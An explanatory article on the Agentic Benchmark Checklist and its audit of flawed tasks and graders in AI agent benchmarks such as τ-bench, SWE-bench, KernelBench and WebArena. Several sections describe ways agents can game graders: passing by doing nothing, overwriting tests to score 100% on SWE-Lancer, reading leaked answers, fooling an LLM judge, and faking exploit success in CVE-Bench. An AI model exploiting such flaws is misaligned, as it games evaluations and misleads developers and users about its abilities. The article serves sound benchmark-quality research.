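# The Agentic Benchmark Checklist: an audit of flawed tasks and graders in AI agent benchmarks

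## What is the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, and what does it check?

The Agentic Benchmark Checklist (ABC) is a list of 43 checks for judging tests of AI agents. An AI agent here is an AI system that carries out a task over several steps using software tools, such as a web browser or a command line. An agentic benchmark is a set of such tasks, each graded automatically. AI companies quote benchmark scores when they release new models, and customers use the scores to choose between products, so it matters whether a high score reflects skill or a quirk of the test.

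Yuxuan Zhu and Daniel Kang of the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign and about two dozen co-authors posted the checklist on arXiv, a preprint server, on 3 July 2025. The paper presenting it, *Establishing Best Practices in Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025), later appeared in the Datasets and Benchmarks track of NeurIPS, a major machine learning conference.

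### One task from start to finish

*τ-bench* ("tau-bench"; Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) tests AI agents on customer-service tasks, such as cancelling and refunding an airline ticket. The airline tasks use a mock airline with a database of 500 users, 300 flights and 2,000 reservations. A language model plays the customer, following instructions that the agent can't see. The agent must follow a written policy and has tools for looking up and changing reservations. The database, the tools and the simulated customer together form the agent's environment.

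Under the policy, customers can cancel any ticket within 24 hours of booking, or if the airline has cancelled the flight. Otherwise, business-class customers can still cancel, but economy customers need travel insurance and a reason it covers. The cancellation tool doesn't enforce these rules, so the agent has to check them itself.

Say this customer booked an economy seat last week, bought no insurance, and has simply changed plans. A competent agent asks for the user ID, the reservation number and the reason, looks up the booking, sees that no rule allows a cancellation, and refuses. When the customer ends the conversation, the grader takes over. The grader is whatever decides if the agent completed the task (here, a short program), and it works by comparing the result with the ground truth, meaning the correct end state that the benchmark's developers worked out in advance. For this task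 the ground truth is an unchanged database. The verdict in τ-bench is a product of two numbers:

r = r_action × r_output

The grader sets r_action to 1 if the final database is identical to the ground truth and to 0 otherwise. It sets r_output to 1 if the agent's messages contain every piece of text that the task requires. This task requires no text, so the agent that refused gets r = 1, which is a pass.

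An agent that gives in and cancels the ticket changes the database and fails, as it should. But an agent that does nothing leaves the database unchanged, so it passes, just like an agent that correctly refuses to cancel. In conference slides with the same title as the paper, Zhu compares these two passes and labels the do-nothing one a false success. Yao and colleagues had already conceded that a pass might be necessary but not sufficient for success. They gave the example of an agent that processes a return before getting the customer's explicit confirmation, a policy violation that doesn't show up in the database.

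### Why agents are hard to grade

A program can mark a multiple-choice exam by comparing each answer with the correct letter. In the Substack post *AI Agent Benchmarks are Broken*, Kang (ddkang) attributes the extra difficulty of agent benchmarks to fragile simulators and the lack of an easy "gold" answer.

The simulator problem arises because an agent needs an environment to act in, so developers have to build or copy a website, a database or a whole computer, and then keep it working. Bugs in this environment can make a task impossible or open a shortcut the developers didn't foresee. Unlike an exam paper, a web page can also change its layout between one agent's test and the next.

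Agents' answers are hard to grade because they are things like code, edited files and long plans, which can be right in many different forms. Two programmers can correctly fix the same bug with completely different code, for example. So the grader can't look for one particular answer and has to check for signs of a right one, such as the program passing its tests, the database ending up in the expected state, or the reply containing a certain number. Any of these signs can be present when the answer is wrong or missing when it is right.

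### How the authors built the checklist

To find the benchmarks that AI developers advertise, the team went through release posts, technical reports and papers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek and Amazon, covering leading models released between January 2024 and March 2025. They also considered benchmarks that had won awards at academic venues. From the resulting 78 benchmarks, they kept only those that involve multistep reasoning or running commands, which ruled out factual quizzes and simple programming exercises.

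It is not entirely clear how many benchmarks were left at that point. The paper's appendix lists the total as 25 agentic benchmarks, but the table it refers to ticks only about 20, and the working list that follows has 17. Most of the gap between the table and the list comes from four sets of mathematics problems, which are marked as agentic in the table but left out of the list. Nothing in the appendix explains the 25. The safer figure is 17, which the paper uses to describe the scope of its study.

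They chose ten of the 17 benchmarks for a full assessment. Each had to be open source, and the set had to cover the different capabilities and grading methods.

| Benchmark | What the agent has to do | How the grader decides |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Fix reported problems in real software projects | Unit tests |
| SWE-Lancer | Complete freelance programming jobs | End-to-end tests |
| KernelBench | Write fast, correct code for graphics chips | Tests on random inputs |
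| BIRD | Turn a question into a database query | Comparison with the results of a reference query |
| Cybench | Solve cybersecurity challenges | Answer matching |
| MLE-bench | Compete in past machine learning contests | Position on the contest leaderboard |
| GAIA | Answer questions that take several steps of research | Answer matching |
| τ-bench | Serve airline and retail customers | Database state and required text |
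| WebArena | Carry out requests on websites | Text matching, a language model as judge, and website state |
| OSWorld | Operate ordinary computer applications | State of the computer |

The ten benchmarks cover a range of types but aren't a random sample, so the share with flaws is weak evidence about agentic benchmarks in general. The authors acknowledge that they didn't look at benchmarks outside their time window, that their list of checks may not be exhaustive, and that more capable agents may create new grading problems. Their findings apply only to the versions they examined, since developers can repair a benchmark at any time.

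The 43 items draw on the team's experience of building benchmarks, good practice in existing ones, known failures, and advice from established fields such as software testing. An appendix traces most items to particular works. For example, the item on "flaky" tests (tests that pass or fail at random) comes from a survey by software engineers, and the item on running a do-nothing agent comes from problems with τ-bench. Because the team drew some items from flaws in the same benchmarks they later assessed, it is not very surprising that checking those items revealed flaws.

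### Two conditions, four kinds of error

The checklist rests on two conditions, which Zhu writes as equivalences:

- **Task validity:** the agent can complete the task ⟺ the agent has the capability that the benchmark targets.
- **Outcome validity:** the grader reports success ⟺ the agent completed the task.

The double arrow means "if and only if". When both conditions hold, they link capability to completion and completion to verdict, so a reader can infer the skill from the score. Each condition can fail in either direction, so there are four possible failures.

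Task validity can fail in two ways. An agent may complete a task without the capability it is meant to test. For example, if the agent finds the developers' solution on the disk and copies it, this fixes the software but doesn't show that the agent can fix software itself. An agent may also have the capability but be unable to complete the task, perhaps because a tool it needs is offline.

Outcome validity fails when the grader's verdict is wrong. The grader can accept a failed attempt (a false pass), such as a bug fix that breaks on an input the tests don't cover, or reject a successful one (a false fail). Anthropic's engineering guidance describes an agent that failed an evaluation as written although it had found a better solution for the user. Shortcuts and false passes raise scores, while impossible tasks and false fails lower them, so a benchmark with all four problems can still produce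 a plausible average.

The two conditions describe an ideal that a benchmark can only approach, because an agent doesn't always simply have or lack a capability. For example, it may handle cancellations correctly nine times out of ten.

It can also be hard to tell which condition has failed. Kang, in an essay, and Zhu, in slides, both use the do-nothing airline agent as an example of a failure of task validity. Yet in the paper's item-by-item assessment, the authors list the same flaw under outcome validity and find nothing wrong with τ-bench's tasks. Both readings are defensible. If the task is to leave the reservation alone, the idle agent completed it and the task was too easy. If the task is to check the rules and turn the customer down, the idle agent didn't complete it and the grader was wrong to pass it. The answer depends on how the developers define the task, and the only definition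 in τ-bench's grader is the final database and the required text.

### The ten items on tasks

The paper labels its items T for tasks, O for outcomes and R for reporting. UIUC Kang Lab's printable version, *Agentic Benchmark Checklist v1*, uses Roman numerals instead. An assessor gives each applicable item a 1 or a 0 and averages the results within each part. Every item in a part counts equally, so failing to state which version of Python the agent should use lowers a benchmark's score as much as leaving the answers where the agent can find them.

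The task items are meant to catch shortcuts and impossible tasks. Three of them cover tools. Developers should state the tool versions, keep outside services available during the test, and make sure the evaluation can handle an outage. Three more cover the environment, and the first is that nothing may carry over from one run to the next.

Item T.5 calls for the agent to be completely isolated from the ground truth. A coding agent can usually open any file on the machine it works on, so if the tests are on that machine, it may be able to read them or overwrite them with tests that always pass. Other leaks are harder to notice. For example, KernelBench runs the reference program just before the agent's program in the same process, so the right answer may still be in memory when the agent's code starts.

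Item T.6 requires an environment that stays the same over time. Violations usually come from live websites. For example, if a grader checks a date by looking for a page element with a certain name, and a redesign changes that name, every agent that picks the right date will then fail. The score drops for reasons unrelated to the agents, and results from different months are no longer comparable. On the project's website, *Establishing Best Practices for Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues advise developers to use frozen copies of websites where they can.

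The last four items cover the implementation's reliability. Someone should have verified the ground truth and confirmed that each task is solvable, and the code should contain no flaws that let an agent pass without doing the work. Item T.9 adds an oracle solver, a program that completes every task automatically, typically by replaying a known solution. If the oracle fails a task, either the task or the grader is broken, and the developers learn this before testing any AI system. An oracle can't detect shortcuts or false passes, though, because even a grader that passed everything would give it a perfect score.

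### The twenty items on outcomes

The checklist groups its outcome items by grading method, because each method fails in its own way. Assessors apply only the items for the methods a benchmark uses, so the number varies widely. MLE-bench had to satisfy one outcome item and WebArena ten.

Matching text is the simplest method. The grader should accept different wordings of the right answer and ignore extra words. If it searches for a piece of text inside a longer reply, it also has to handle negation, since "refundable" appears in "non-refundable". Item O.b.2 covers another problem, which is that an agent can list every possible answer. In one of τ-bench's retail tasks, the agent's replies must contain the amounts 54.04 and 41.64. An agent that works out the customer's options will mention both, but an agent that pastes in every price it can find might also mention both, and the grader can't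 distinguish between them. Item O.b.3 requires a ground truth too complex to match by guessing. A required text of "4" is a poor choice, and an empty one is worse because any reply would match it.

Some developers grade answers with a language model, called an LLM judge. The judge can handle free text, but it also makes mistakes. In one WebArena task, it accepted "45 + 8 minutes" when the correct answer was 63 minutes. Under item O.c.1, developers need evidence that the judge is accurate, consistent with itself and in agreement with people. They could have people grade a sample of answers, compare those grades with the judge's, and run the judge on the same answers several times to check whether its grades stay the same. A related item covers answers written to fool the judge.

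Graders check code by running tests. Unit tests check individual parts of a program, and end-to-end tests imitate a user working through the whole program. The checklist calls for verifying both kinds of test and measuring their quality, for example by how much of the code they exercise. End-to-end tests should also cover every path a user might take and give the same result each time. Fuzz tests run a program on many generated inputs, which should include edge cases, vary enough, and affect the program's output. The paper illustrates the last requirement with the softmax function, which turns a list of n numbers into n positive numbers that add up to 1. The mean of its output is therefore always 1/n, so a program that ignored its input and returned 1/n would pass every fuzz test of that calculation.

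The airline example uses state matching. The ground truth should include every end state that a successful agent could reach, or the grader will fail some agents that succeeded. The grader should also check what should have stayed the same, so that an agent doesn't pass if it cancels the right booking but also deletes a stranger's. The expected change should be complex enough that an agent can't produce it by accident or by doing nothing.

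The remaining three items deal with tasks that require a chain of reasoning. If the grader compares final answers, the instructions should specify the answer format, and a lucky guess should be unlikely to succeed. If no correct answer exists, as when an agent trains a model to predict as well as possible, the developers need a quality measure that an agent can raise only by doing the task well.

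### The thirteen items on reporting

Developers can't always rule out every flaw, especially with LLM judges and software tests, so the checklist includes reporting items. Six are about openness and clarity: publishing the data and the grading code, guarding against models that have seen the tasks in training, updating the tasks, and explaining what the benchmark measures and whether it measures a model or the software around it. Three cover the disclosure of known flaws, including an estimate of how much they matter. Four help readers interpret the results, with confidence intervals, guidance on flaws, and scores for people and for trivial agents.

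The authors show what such an estimate could look like for BIRD, the database benchmark. Using another group's corrections, they put the share of wrong reference queries at e = 11.65%. If an agent's measured score is p₀, they estimate its true success rate as

μ = e + (1 − 2e)p₀

This equals (1 − e)p₀ + e(1 − p₀), the passes judged against good reference queries plus the fails judged against bad ones. The top system's score falls from 74.9% to about 69%, with a 95% confidence interval of 66.8% to 71.4%, and its true rank could be anywhere from 1st to 13th. The formula is crude because it counts an answer as correct whenever a bad reference query rejected it. This is far too generous to weak systems, and raises one system's score from 6.3% to over 16%. Still, a lead of one or two percentage points means little when more than a tenth of the answer key is wrong.

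Item R.13, the trivial-agent baseline, is probably the easiest check on the list. Developers run a program with no relevant skill, such as one that does nothing, and publish its score. Ideally the score is zero. If it isn't, readers know how much of every other score could be earned without skill. Running more trials doesn't replace this check. Yao and colleagues proposed a stricter measure for τ-bench, pass^k, which is the chance that an agent succeeds in all of k attempts at the same task. On the retail tasks, the score of the language model GPT-4o fell from about 61% on a single attempt to under 25% for eight in a row, but a do-nothing agent's score wouldn't fall, because it behaves identically every time. Of the ten benchmarks, only GAIA had a result that the assessors accepted as a trivial-agent baseline, which was the score of a search engine.

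## What flaws did the audit find, and how far did they distort scores?

Zhu and colleagues quantified flaws in six of the ten benchmarks, not counting BIRD, which had wrong reference queries. They also repaired CVE-Bench, a cybersecurity benchmark that some of them had built. The figures range from about 1 percentage point to 100 and apply to the versions examined in 2025. They measure different things, and only some measure the error in a real agent's score.

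### Passing by doing nothing

τ-bench has many tasks like the one with the non-refundable ticket. It has 50 airline tasks and 115 retail tasks, according to *MUA-RL* (2025), a paper about training agents to deal with users. In 38% of the airline tasks (19) and 6% of the retail tasks (7), the correct end state is an unchanged database and the grader requires no particular text. Zhu and colleagues ran an agent that ends the conversation at once, and it passed all of these tasks. Its 38% on the airline tasks is higher than the 35% they cite for an agent based on GPT-4o.

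The audit also tested an agent that changes nothing and outputs all the data, so its response includes every possible answer. It scored 40% on the airline tasks and 9.6% on the retail tasks. It passed only one more airline task and four more retail tasks than the do-nothing agent, so most of the score inflation comes from tasks with an empty ground truth.

The flaw affects the airline tasks much more than the retail ones. The do-nothing agent passes 26 of the 165 tasks in the two sets combined, or about 16%. Kang's essay correctly gives 38% for the airline tasks, but also wrongly gives it for τ-bench as a whole.

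### Tests that miss bugs

Each SWE-bench task gives the agent a bug report and the code of a real Python project. The agent writes a patch, a set of edits to the code. The grader then runs unit tests that failed before the developers' own fix and should now pass, along with tests that passed before the fix and should still pass. If the patch passes all of them, the task counts as solved. A faulty patch can pass if the tests don't cover everything the report asked for.

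One task involves PolyFit, a function in the charting library seaborn that fits a curve to pairs of x and y values. The agent must make it handle missing values. The original test uses data with values missing from the same rows of x and y. An IBM agent wrote a patch that removes missing values from x and y separately, then stops with an error if the two lists have different lengths. The patch passes the test because the lengths match, but it doesn't solve the problem, because users get an error if only x has a missing value.

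In *UTBoost*, Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) built a system to find such cases. (Kang is also a co-author, so the audit drew on its own team's earlier work.) The system starts with agents' patches from the public leaderboard that passed the original tests. GPT-4o reads the bug report, the original tests and an outline of the project, and narrows down where a new test belongs, first to a few files, then to functions, then to lines. It makes 61 attempts per task to write tests, most with its randomness raised for more variety.

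UTBoost then runs the new tests on two copies of the project, one with the agent's patch and one with the developers' own fix, called the reference patch. If P is the program with the reference patch, P′ the program with the agent's patch and T the set of tests, the results should satisfy

P(T) = P′(T)

because both patches are supposed to solve the same problem. When the results differ, UTBoost flags the task, and two of the authors read the tests and patches to decide whether the original tests were at fault. In the seaborn task, a new test with gaps only in x was enough to expose the IBM patch.

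The method relies on the reference patch being correct. A generated test could also require a detail of the developers' fix that wasn't in the bug report, which is why the manual review matters. UTBoost works only on tasks that at least one agent had passed (about 82% of SWE-bench Verified and 75% of SWE-bench Lite at the time), so it could have missed weak tests in the rest.

It found weak tests in 26 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified and 23 of the 300 in SWE-bench Lite, a smaller set of self-contained bug fixes. OpenAI had paid 93 developers to vet the Verified tasks, but they were mainly looking for vague descriptions and for tests that rejected correct solutions. On the tasks with weak tests, most patches that had passed the original tests also passed the new ones. The new tests caught errors in 92 of 584 such patches in Verified and 170 of 599 in Lite.

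UTBoost also repaired the log parser, which reads test results from the grader's text log. When a test's name and result were on different lines, the old parser could mistake a stray comment for the name. This caused errors in the test lists for more than half the tasks in both sets. The repaired parser exposed 79 patches that had wrongly passed in Verified and 64 in Lite. Both methods caught some of the same patches, so the combined totals are 169 in Verified and 176 in Lite.

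Together, the two repairs changed the rankings of 11 of 45 agents on Verified (24.4%) and 18 of 44 on Lite (40.9%). Kang's essay attributes these changes to the extra tests alone, but the repaired parser exposed almost half of the wrong passes on Verified.

The scores changed very little. In Yu and colleagues' before-and-after leaderboards, agents lost between 0 and 1.6 points on Verified, with a mean of about 0.7, and between 0 and 2.7 points on Lite, with a mean of about 1.2. Amazon's agent had led Verified with 55.0%, ahead of devlo with 54.2%. After the corrections, both had 53.6% and shared first place. No agent on Verified moved by more than two places. Many agents had almost the same score, so losing credit for a patch or two could change the order.

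An appendix to the ABC paper swaps the ranking figures, giving 40.9% for Verified and 24.4% for Lite. It also gives the "overestimation of agent performance", which sounds like an average, as 2.3 points for Verified and 1.6 for Lite. These figures look swapped too, since no agent on Verified lost more than 1.6 points. Even when swapped back, they are close to the largest losses in each set and well above the typical ones.

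KernelBench also has tests that miss bugs, with a much larger measured effect. The agent gets code written in PyTorch, a machine learning library, and has to write a kernel, a small program that does the same calculation faster on a graphics chip. The grader runs both versions on random inputs and compares the outputs. The numbers vary, but the arrays always have the same shape and memory layout, so a kernel that works only for that shape and layout will pass. For example, a program can transpose a table without moving any numbers in memory, by changing the order in which it reads them. A kernel that ignores this change and reads straight through memory will get a transposed table wrong, but it will still pass if every test table is in the ordinary order.

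To measure the effect, Zhu and colleagues took three generated kernels for each task in KernelBench's first level and had o3-mini, an OpenAI model, look for possible flaws and write a test for each. They checked the tests by hand, then ran them on all the kernels from *The AI CUDA Engineer*, an earlier project by Lange and colleagues. The share of kernels originally counted as correct was 31 percentage points too high.

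That number applies to one system's kernels, and it depends on what counts as correct. An engineer who needs a kernel for only one input shape might accept some of those that failed. It isn't surprising that the figure is much larger than for SWE-bench, since weak tests affected about one in twenty tasks in SWE-bench Verified, while KernelBench generated inputs in the same narrow way throughout.

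### Errors on the web

WebArena's LLM judge accepted "45 + 8 minutes" as the answer to a task that asks how long it takes to walk from MIT to Harvard and then drive to Boston's Logan airport. The agent's answer adds up to 53 minutes, but the correct answer is 63.

The judge also accepts an empty reply when the reference answer is "N/A". This helps a do-nothing agent pass 4.4% of the tasks, or about 36 of the 812 that a later audit, *WebArena Verified*, covers. WebArena's text matching, like τ-bench's, lets an agent pass by listing several answers.

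Zhu and colleagues estimate that WebArena's flaws raise scores by 1.4 to 5.2 points, but they don't explain which agents or tasks produce the low and high figures. Kang's essay gives the lower figure as 1.6. The paper is also inconsistent about WebArena's judge. In the main text, Zhu and colleagues criticise WebArena for not validating the judge, but in the item-by-item assessment they credit it with having measured the judge's accuracy. The judge's verdict on the Boston route was wrong whether or not the judge was validated, but a single example can't show how often it makes such mistakes.

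In OSWorld, the flaw lowered scores. Some of its tasks have the agent use Chrome on live websites, and changes to those sites had broken 13 of the 46 Chrome tasks. In one, the grader still looked for a page element, "search-date", that no longer existed. The team reports that the broken tasks made the score of UI-TARS, then the best open-source agent on OSWorld, 28 points too low. The team's repository, uiuc-kang-lab's *Agentic Benchmark Checklist*, has patches for these tasks and for τ-bench.

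However, the 13 broken tasks are themselves 28% of the 46 Chrome tasks. It seems safer to read the 28% as that share, and therefore as the most that any agent could have lost. A broken task lowers an agent's score only if the agent could otherwise have done it. If UI-TARS could have done half of the broken tasks, repairing them would raise its Chrome score by about 14 points, and a 28-point gain would require it to succeed at all 13. The Chrome tasks are also just one section of OSWorld, so the effect on an agent's overall score would be smaller.

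### Graders that agents could fool

In SWE-Lancer, agents could alter the tests that graded them, so they could score 100% without doing the tasks. Zhu and colleagues don't report any agent doing this on its own initiative, so the 100% isn't evidence that published SWE-Lancer scores were too high.

CVE-Bench measures whether agents can exploit known security flaws in web applications. Its developers used the checklist to repair it, so scores can be compared before and after. For one type of attack, the grader had treated a trace in a log as proof of success, but agents could leave the trace without the attack having worked. This inflated the results by 32.5 points. Another check had a shortcut that let agents trigger the success signal without attacking the application. The developers suspected a bug because agents kept passing that check in trial runs, and closing the shortcut lowered success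 rates by 10 points.

These two figures are some of the better evidence in the paper because they come from agents that were trying to do the task and had not been built to exploit the grader. The abstract rounds the 32.5 points and says that the checklist reduced overestimation by 33%, which a reader could easily misread as removing a third of the error.

### What each number measures

The paper lists most of its figures together as over- or underestimates of performance. The table below groups them by what they actually measure and uses the corrected ranges for SWE-bench.

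| Benchmark | Figure | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| τ-bench | 38% airline, 6% retail | Score of an agent that does nothing |
| τ-bench | 40% airline, 9.6% retail | Score of an agent that outputs all the data |
| SWE-Lancer | 100% | Score that a cheating agent could reach |
| SWE-bench Verified | 0 to 1.6 points too high | Error in real agents' scores |
| SWE-bench Lite | 0 to 2.7 points too high | Error in real agents' scores |
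| KernelBench | 31 points too high | Error in the results of one system |
| CVE-Bench | 32.5 and 10 points too high | Error in real agents' scores, from two separate flaws |
| WebArena | 1.4 to 5.2 points too high | Estimated error, with no breakdown |
| OSWorld | 28 points too low | Share of Chrome tasks that were broken |

A trivial agent's score shows how many points an agent can get without solving the tasks, and a cheating agent's score shows how much an agent could gain by finding and exploiting a flaw in the grader. Neither score can be used to correct another agent's score. That requires fixing the flaw and regrading that agent's work, as the teams did for SWE-bench and CVE-Bench.

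An agent that scores 60% on τ-bench's airline tasks has passed 30 of the 50. It may have handled all 30 correctly, looking up every booking, applying the policy and turning customers down when it should have. But 19 of the 50 tasks need no change to the database, and an agent can pass those even if it gets confused or gives up. If it passed all 19 that way, it earned only the other 11 tasks, or 22 of its 60 points. The share it earned could also fall anywhere in between, and someone would have to read the agent's conversations on those 19 tasks to find out.

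The paper describes τ-bench as overestimating performance by 38%, but this is strictly true only of the do-nothing agent. Subtracting 38 points from every agent's score would be a mistake, because an active agent can fail a task that an idle one passes, for example by cancelling a ticket it should have left alone. It would also put the GPT-4o agent, which scored 35%, below zero.

The same care is needed with the paper's most quoted claim, that flaws can distort performance estimates by "up to 100% in relative terms". The paper doesn't define the phrase. Let m be the measured score and t the score that the agent deserved. One possible meaning is the share of the measured score that the agent didn't earn:

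(m − t) / m

This is 100% whenever t is zero. It fits the do-nothing agent, which scored 38% and deserved nothing, and the agent that tampers with SWE-Lancer's tests. Another possible meaning is the error relative to the deserved score:

(m − t) / t

With this formula, 100% would mean that the measured score is double the correct one, such as 60% for an agent that deserved 30%. But the formula is undefined when t is zero, so it can't describe either of those two agents. The first meaning is therefore more likely.

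On that reading, the 100% is a worst case, which an agent reaches by having no skill or by cheating. It doesn't mean published scores are typically wrong by that much, or that readers should halve them. Amazon's agent fell from 55.0% to 53.6% on SWE-bench Verified, a relative error of about 2.5%. The website by Zhu and colleagues gives a misrepresentation of up to 40%, and Kang's essay gives a range of 1.6% to 100%. Both ranges combine the scores of agents built to expose a flaw with errors in the scores of agents that were trying to do the work.

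## Do the results support Kang's claim that agent benchmarks are broken?

Kang argues that people use benchmark scores to make important decisions, that most popular agent benchmarks have serious flaws, and that these flaws change scores and rankings, so people shouldn't take the scores at face value. The word "broken" appears in the titles of both Kang's 2025 essay and a talk that FAR.AI, an AI safety organisation, published that November. *Text-to-SQL Benchmarks Are Broken*, a 2026 conference talk by Kang, extended the claim to database benchmarks. The evidence supports most of the argument, but the flaws matter far more on some benchmarks than on others.

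### What depends on the scores

The essay starts from the idea that benchmarks guide research and industry. The project website adds product plans and customers' choice of model to the list. The FAR.AI talk adds policy, but Kang doesn't name a policy that relied on a flawed score. The nearest example in the talk is KernelBench, which people have cited as evidence that AI agents can do AI research on their own. The commercial part of the claim is easier to accept, since developers advertise benchmark scores when they release models.

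Kang's 2026 slides describe a more direct effect on research. BIRD is a "text-to-SQL" benchmark, in which a model turns English questions into queries in SQL, the standard language for databases. Kang's team trained a small open model on 164 BIRD questions, using either the original reference queries, of which 53.3% were wrong, or corrected ones. According to the slides, the model trained on the original queries did about 5% worse on 91 other questions. That difference is only four or five questions, so it is weak evidence about the size of the effect. But the model had also picked up the annotators' habit of leaving out a keyword that stops a query from counting the same person twice.

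### Different versions of the same results

The sources differ on which model the do-nothing agent beat on τ-bench's airline tasks. In the ABC paper, the do-nothing agent scored 38% and an agent based on GPT-4o scored 35%. Zhu's conference slides also give 35% for the losing model, but list it as o3-mini-high. In the FAR.AI talk it is o4-mini-high, and in the written summary of the talk it is o3-mini.

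GPT-4o and o3-mini-high may both have scored 35%, but neither the talk nor its summary gives a score for the model it names. Which model was used doesn't matter much. With only 50 tasks, the do-nothing agent's 38% is less than two tasks above 35%, so the model could easily have scored higher than the agent. The do-nothing agent's 19 passes would be a problem even if every model had beaten it.

The talk also changes the KernelBench result. Kang says that 31% of the passing kernels from the company Sakana AI were incorrect. In the paper, the share of kernels counted as correct was 31 percentage points too high. The two statements agree only if every kernel passed. If 80% had passed, for example, about 39% of the passes would have been wrong, so the talk may understate the error.

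### How many of the ten have serious flaws?

The essay reports "severe issues" in eight of the ten benchmarks. The paper lists seven benchmarks with flawed tasks, seven with flawed grading and all ten with gaps in their reporting. According to the talk, "pretty much every" widely used benchmark has issues. The table below shows how many checklist items each benchmark passed, from the paper's item-by-item assessment, and its overall score from Zhu and colleagues' website.

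| Benchmark | Outcome items passed | Task items passed | Reporting items passed | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLE-bench | 1 of 1 | 9 of 10 | 12 of 13 | 94.1 |
| Cybench | 2 of 2 | 10 of 10 | 9 of 13 | 89.7 |
| GAIA | 2 of 2 | 6 of 10 | 7 of 13 | 71.3 |
| τ-bench | 4 of 8 | 10 of 10 | 6 of 13 | 65.4 |
| OSWorld | 2 of 3 | 8 of 10 | 6 of 13 | 64.3 |
| SWE-Lancer | 2 of 4 | 8 of 10 | 7 of 13 | 61.3 |
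| SWE-bench Verified | 1 of 2 | 10 of 10 | 4 of 13 | 60.3 |
| BIRD | 2 of 4 | 6 of 10 | 6 of 13 | 52.1 |
| WebArena | 5 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 6 of 13 | 45.4 |
| KernelBench | 0 of 3 | 8 of 10 | 7 of 13 | 44.6 |

The overall score is the average of the three percentages. The counts of seven are much stricter, because they include any benchmark that misses a single item. By that rule, all ten benchmarks except Cybench have a flaw in their tasks or grading.

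The essay doesn't explain how it gets from nine to eight. Leaving out MLE-bench would give eight, and would be reasonable because its only miss in these two parts is that its instructions don't state the versions of tools such as Python. That miss puts it among the seven benchmarks that the essay says "contain shortcuts or impossible tasks", although the assessors found neither in it. GAIA is on the same list because it doesn't state tool versions or limits on the use of web services, and has no standard way to handle errors and no oracle solver. These omissions could cause problems, but the assessors don't give an example of a GAIA task that went wrong because of them.

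Equal weights also hide how serious a flaw is. SWE-Lancer let agents rewrite their own tests and score 100% without doing any work. It failed two task items for this, which lowered its overall score by less than seven points. It still scored higher than SWE-bench Verified, where the measured errors were less than 3 points. The missing version numbers alone lowered MLE-bench's score by half as much as this flaw lowered SWE-Lancer's.

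Benchmarks with more grading methods have more chances to fail a checklist item. The three with perfect outcome scores had only one or two items to pass, while WebArena had ten.

The assessment is inconsistent with the rest of the paper in more places than τ-bench's do-nothing flaw and WebArena's judge. KernelBench passes the item on clearing old data between runs, although the main text says it fails. The assessors counted the leftover answers in memory under a different item. SWE-bench Verified passes the item on verified tests, but the note beside it says that the benchmark's paper doesn't mention any verification. The note seems to describe the original SWE-bench, since OpenAI had developers vet the Verified tasks.

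Changing these scores wouldn't add or remove any of the nine benchmarks. If the do-nothing flaw counted as a task flaw, τ-bench would be the eighth benchmark with flawed tasks. The other changes would lower some scores that were already below 100.

A better count would include only benchmarks where someone has shown a wrong verdict, an impossible task or a way to pass without doing the work. Seven of the ten qualify: τ-bench, OSWorld, SWE-Lancer, SWE-bench Verified, BIRD, WebArena and KernelBench. So Kang is right that most of them have real flaws. It is harder to defend calling the flaws "severe" in all seven, because the measured errors on SWE-bench Verified and WebArena were only a few points.

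The essay also overstates the results when it says that eight of the ten benchmarks "fail to disclose known issues". The only reporting item that exactly eight benchmarks failed covers guidance on interpreting results in light of the flaws. The item closest to disclosure covers whether developers discuss how unavoidable flaws might affect the results. Six benchmarks passed it, although the assessors called two of those discussions insufficient.

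### A correction that assumes too much

BIRD is a good test of whether flaws change scores and rankings, because Kang's group has both estimated and measured the effect. BIRD's grader runs the agent's query and a reference query on the same database and compares the results. If the reference query is wrong, the grade may be wrong too.

Zhu and colleagues calculate the corrected score as μ = e + (1 − 2e)p₀, where p₀ is the measured score and e is the share of wrong reference queries, which they put at 11.65%. The correction raises the score of T5-Base, an older language model in last place, from 6.3% to about 16.5%.

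The formula treats every verdict from a wrong reference query as wrong. It also assumes that agents pass these questions as often as the others. To see what this involves, let a be the share of fails from wrong reference queries in which the agent was actually right, and b the share of passes from them in which it was actually wrong. Then

μ = p₀ + e[a(1 − p₀) − bp₀]

This version, and the calculations below, aren't in the paper. Setting a and b to 1 gives the paper's formula.

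A weak system is unlikely to have a = 1. T5-Base fails almost every question, presumably because it writes bad queries, and most of these would still fail against a corrected reference. If a were 0, its true score would be at most 6.3%. A do-nothing agent in the same appendix is an even clearer case, because it scores 0% on BIRD but the formula would give it 11.65%.

The formula moves every score towards 50%. It shrinks the gaps between systems by about 23% but never changes their order, so it can't show whether wrong reference queries distorted the rankings. The top system could rank anywhere from 1st to 13th because of ordinary sampling error combined with these smaller gaps.

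### What happened when the team fixed the answers

Jin and Zhu (2026), working with Yoojin Choi and Kang, measured the effect directly in *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards*. They first audited BIRD Mini-Dev, a set of 498 BIRD questions, and Spider 2.0-Snow, a text-to-SQL benchmark outside the original ten. An AI agent using OpenAI's o3 model queried each database to test the reference answer and reported any problems. Two of the researchers independently checked each example it flagged, and all four discussed the disagreements. The researchers then looked for the same mistakes in examples the agent hadn't flagged.

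They found errors in 263 of the 498 BIRD examples (52.8%) and in 76 of the 121 Spider 2.0-Snow examples with public reference queries (62.8%). One BIRD question asks which state special schools have the most students in grades 1 through 12, but the reference query uses a column that also includes kindergarten. Misunderstandings of the database or its data were the most common problem, affecting 152 of the BIRD examples. Ambiguous questions affected 78, some of which had other problems too. These errors don't make every verdict wrong.

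The 11.65% in the formula came from corrections by a group called Arcwise. Yet Jin and Zhu credit Arcwise with finding errors in 161 of the 498 examples, or 32.3%. The lower figure covers only wrong reference queries, which may explain some of the difference. The formula gives absurd results if e is above 50%. With e = 52.8%, the top system's score would fall from 74.9% to 48.6% and T5-Base's would rise from 6.3% to 52.4%, so the worst system would rank above the best.

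To see how the errors affected scores, the team drew 100 questions at random from BIRD's full development set of 1,534 and corrected the 48 that needed it. They fixed reference queries in 41 cases and rewrote some questions and background notes. In six cases they changed the database so that a wrong query would no longer return the right result by luck. They then ran 16 open-source agents on the original and corrected versions.

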